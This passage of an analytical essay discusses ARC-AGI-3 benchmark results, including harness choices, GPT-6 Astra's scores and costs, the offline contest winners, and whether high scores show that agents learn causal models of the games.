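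A perfect public score is still much weaker evidence than a perfect private one, because anyone can play the public games while designing a harness. Even a designer who never writes down a game rule may keep features that happen to help on those 25 games. A prizewinner in an early round of the offline contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

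### GPT-6 Astra and the change of policy

On September 3, the foundation published two official scores for one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, it scored 99.9%. The foundation ran both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning:

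| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions. It also raised the Standard score by 24 points, but didn't consistently change the Provider Adapter score. This fits OpenAI's account from July. Thinking longer on every turn helps a model that has to work out the game again each time, but is unnecessary if the model retains what it has already worked out.

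Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* in The Next Web. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller history probably accounts for much of the adapter's advantage.

The Next Web also criticises a comparison that many outlets, itself included, had published between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large difference. Even when OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. The headline's claim that the harness deserves all the credit is therefore wrong, because the better model also made a large difference.

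The foundation now reports both kinds of result on its official leaderboard and labels each one. This is a concession, because its launch policy allowed no harness for official scores. But it has kept its original objection. The Provider Adapter contains nothing specific to these games, and harnesses like Schema remain on the community leaderboard. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the most general harness ideas would be built into the models' own services, as step-by-step reasoning was. Preserved reasoning and compaction are examples of this.

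Publishing both scores is the right decision. Developers who want to know how well an agent will work in practice need the Provider Adapter score. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, particularly now that the Provider Adapter score is so close to its maximum.

### November and December

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest scores. Added to the earlier ones, they produce this history of the official test:

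| Model | Month of report | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz had given Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79%. The model leads on the Standard harness with either figure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 20 points apart on the Standard harness but only 2.5 points apart on the Provider Adapter.

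The foundation announced the results of its offline contest on December 4. Entrants had to submit a complete system that ran on limited hardware without internet access, so they couldn't use commercial models. Tufa Labs, whose StochasticGoose had won the 2025 preview, won again with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100%.

Tufa Labs' preview entry, StochasticGoose, looked for actions that would change the picture. By June 2026, the team had switched to a completely different approach. In its new entry, The Duck, a small open-weight language model plays by writing and running Python code, much as in the Duke harness. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, and that most of the improvement came from better models and from showing the model the grid as an image as well as text.

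Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test hypotheses about the rules with short sequences of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which they can consult after earlier parts of the game have dropped out of the model's memory. The system ran on one graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements rather than to any one.

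The entrants designed their systems for ARC-AGI-3 with access to the public games, and the systems then did well on hidden games that were deliberately different. So a harness's success can carry over to unseen games of the same format, contrary to what the foundation concluded in the spring. The contest didn't test whether it also carries over to other kinds of problem.

### Does a perfect score show a causal model?

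The foundation writes that ARC-AGI-3 required AI to "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and that GPT-6 Astra "clears this bar". As evidence, it cites that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra also described each game in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

The action counts rule out blind search, which needed thousands of actions for the second level of one public game. An agent that needs fewer actions than a person who solved the same level must be predicting what most of its actions will do. Later levels also arrange familiar mechanics in new ways, so repeating a memorised sequence wouldn't work.

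The comparison with people is a little less impressive than it sounds. The foundation paid its testers $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for efficiency, so they had no particular reason to use few actions. The models didn't know how they would be scored either, but people use extra actions when they are curious or press a key while thinking. Astra also cost an average of about $340 per game with the Provider Adapter. Still, a model that beats the median successful player on 96% of levels is clearly learning these games very well.

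The written rules are more direct evidence of what the agent knows, but nobody has scored them. They may be incomplete in places that didn't matter for winning, as GPT-5.2's causal graphs were in the crystal laboratory. The foundation has each game's code, so it could check whether Astra's rules correctly predict the results of actions Astra never tried.

**The games are also much easier to experiment on than most real systems.** Their mechanics are deterministic, so one trial shows what an action does in a given state. Because nothing happens without an action, an agent can't mistake a spontaneous change for the effect of its own key press, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in AutumnBench. Many of the problems that make causal learning hard, such as noise, confounding and misleading archives, don't arise. In games with an undo action, the agent can also return to the same position and try something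 else, which a doctor or an economist can't do.

The agent does have to cope with hidden state and find the goal without help, and models from early 2026 could hardly do either. But an agent could learn to do both and still be fooled by the two lamps, because it has never needed to distinguish what it sees from what it causes.

Training data is harder to assess. OpenAI may have trained Astra on imitations of the public games. The foundation has been testing models on the same semi-private games since March, so they have passed through companies' servers many times. The more of the mechanics Astra had already practised, the weaker its score is as evidence of how it learns something new.

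The offline contest makes it unlikely that leaked games explain Astra's score. Its games never go to a commercial model's servers, and Frieder's agents weren't trained on the test games and learned about each one only through their context and files. Systems much weaker than Astra can therefore learn most of the hidden games as they play. The contest doesn't rule out that Astra practiced on imitations of the games, and some contest entrants also trained their models on recorded play.

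ARC-AGI-3's biggest gap is that it never scores an agent on a changed mechanism. New levels bring new layouts and combinations, but the rules the agent has learned still hold. If a switch opens a gate in level 2, the same switch never closes it in a later level. An agent with a large set of reliable habits can therefore score as high as one with a causal model of the switch.

The foundation could test this with its existing games. It could reverse one mechanic in a late level without announcing it, then compare how many actions the agent needs with how many a fresh copy needs after practising only the controls.
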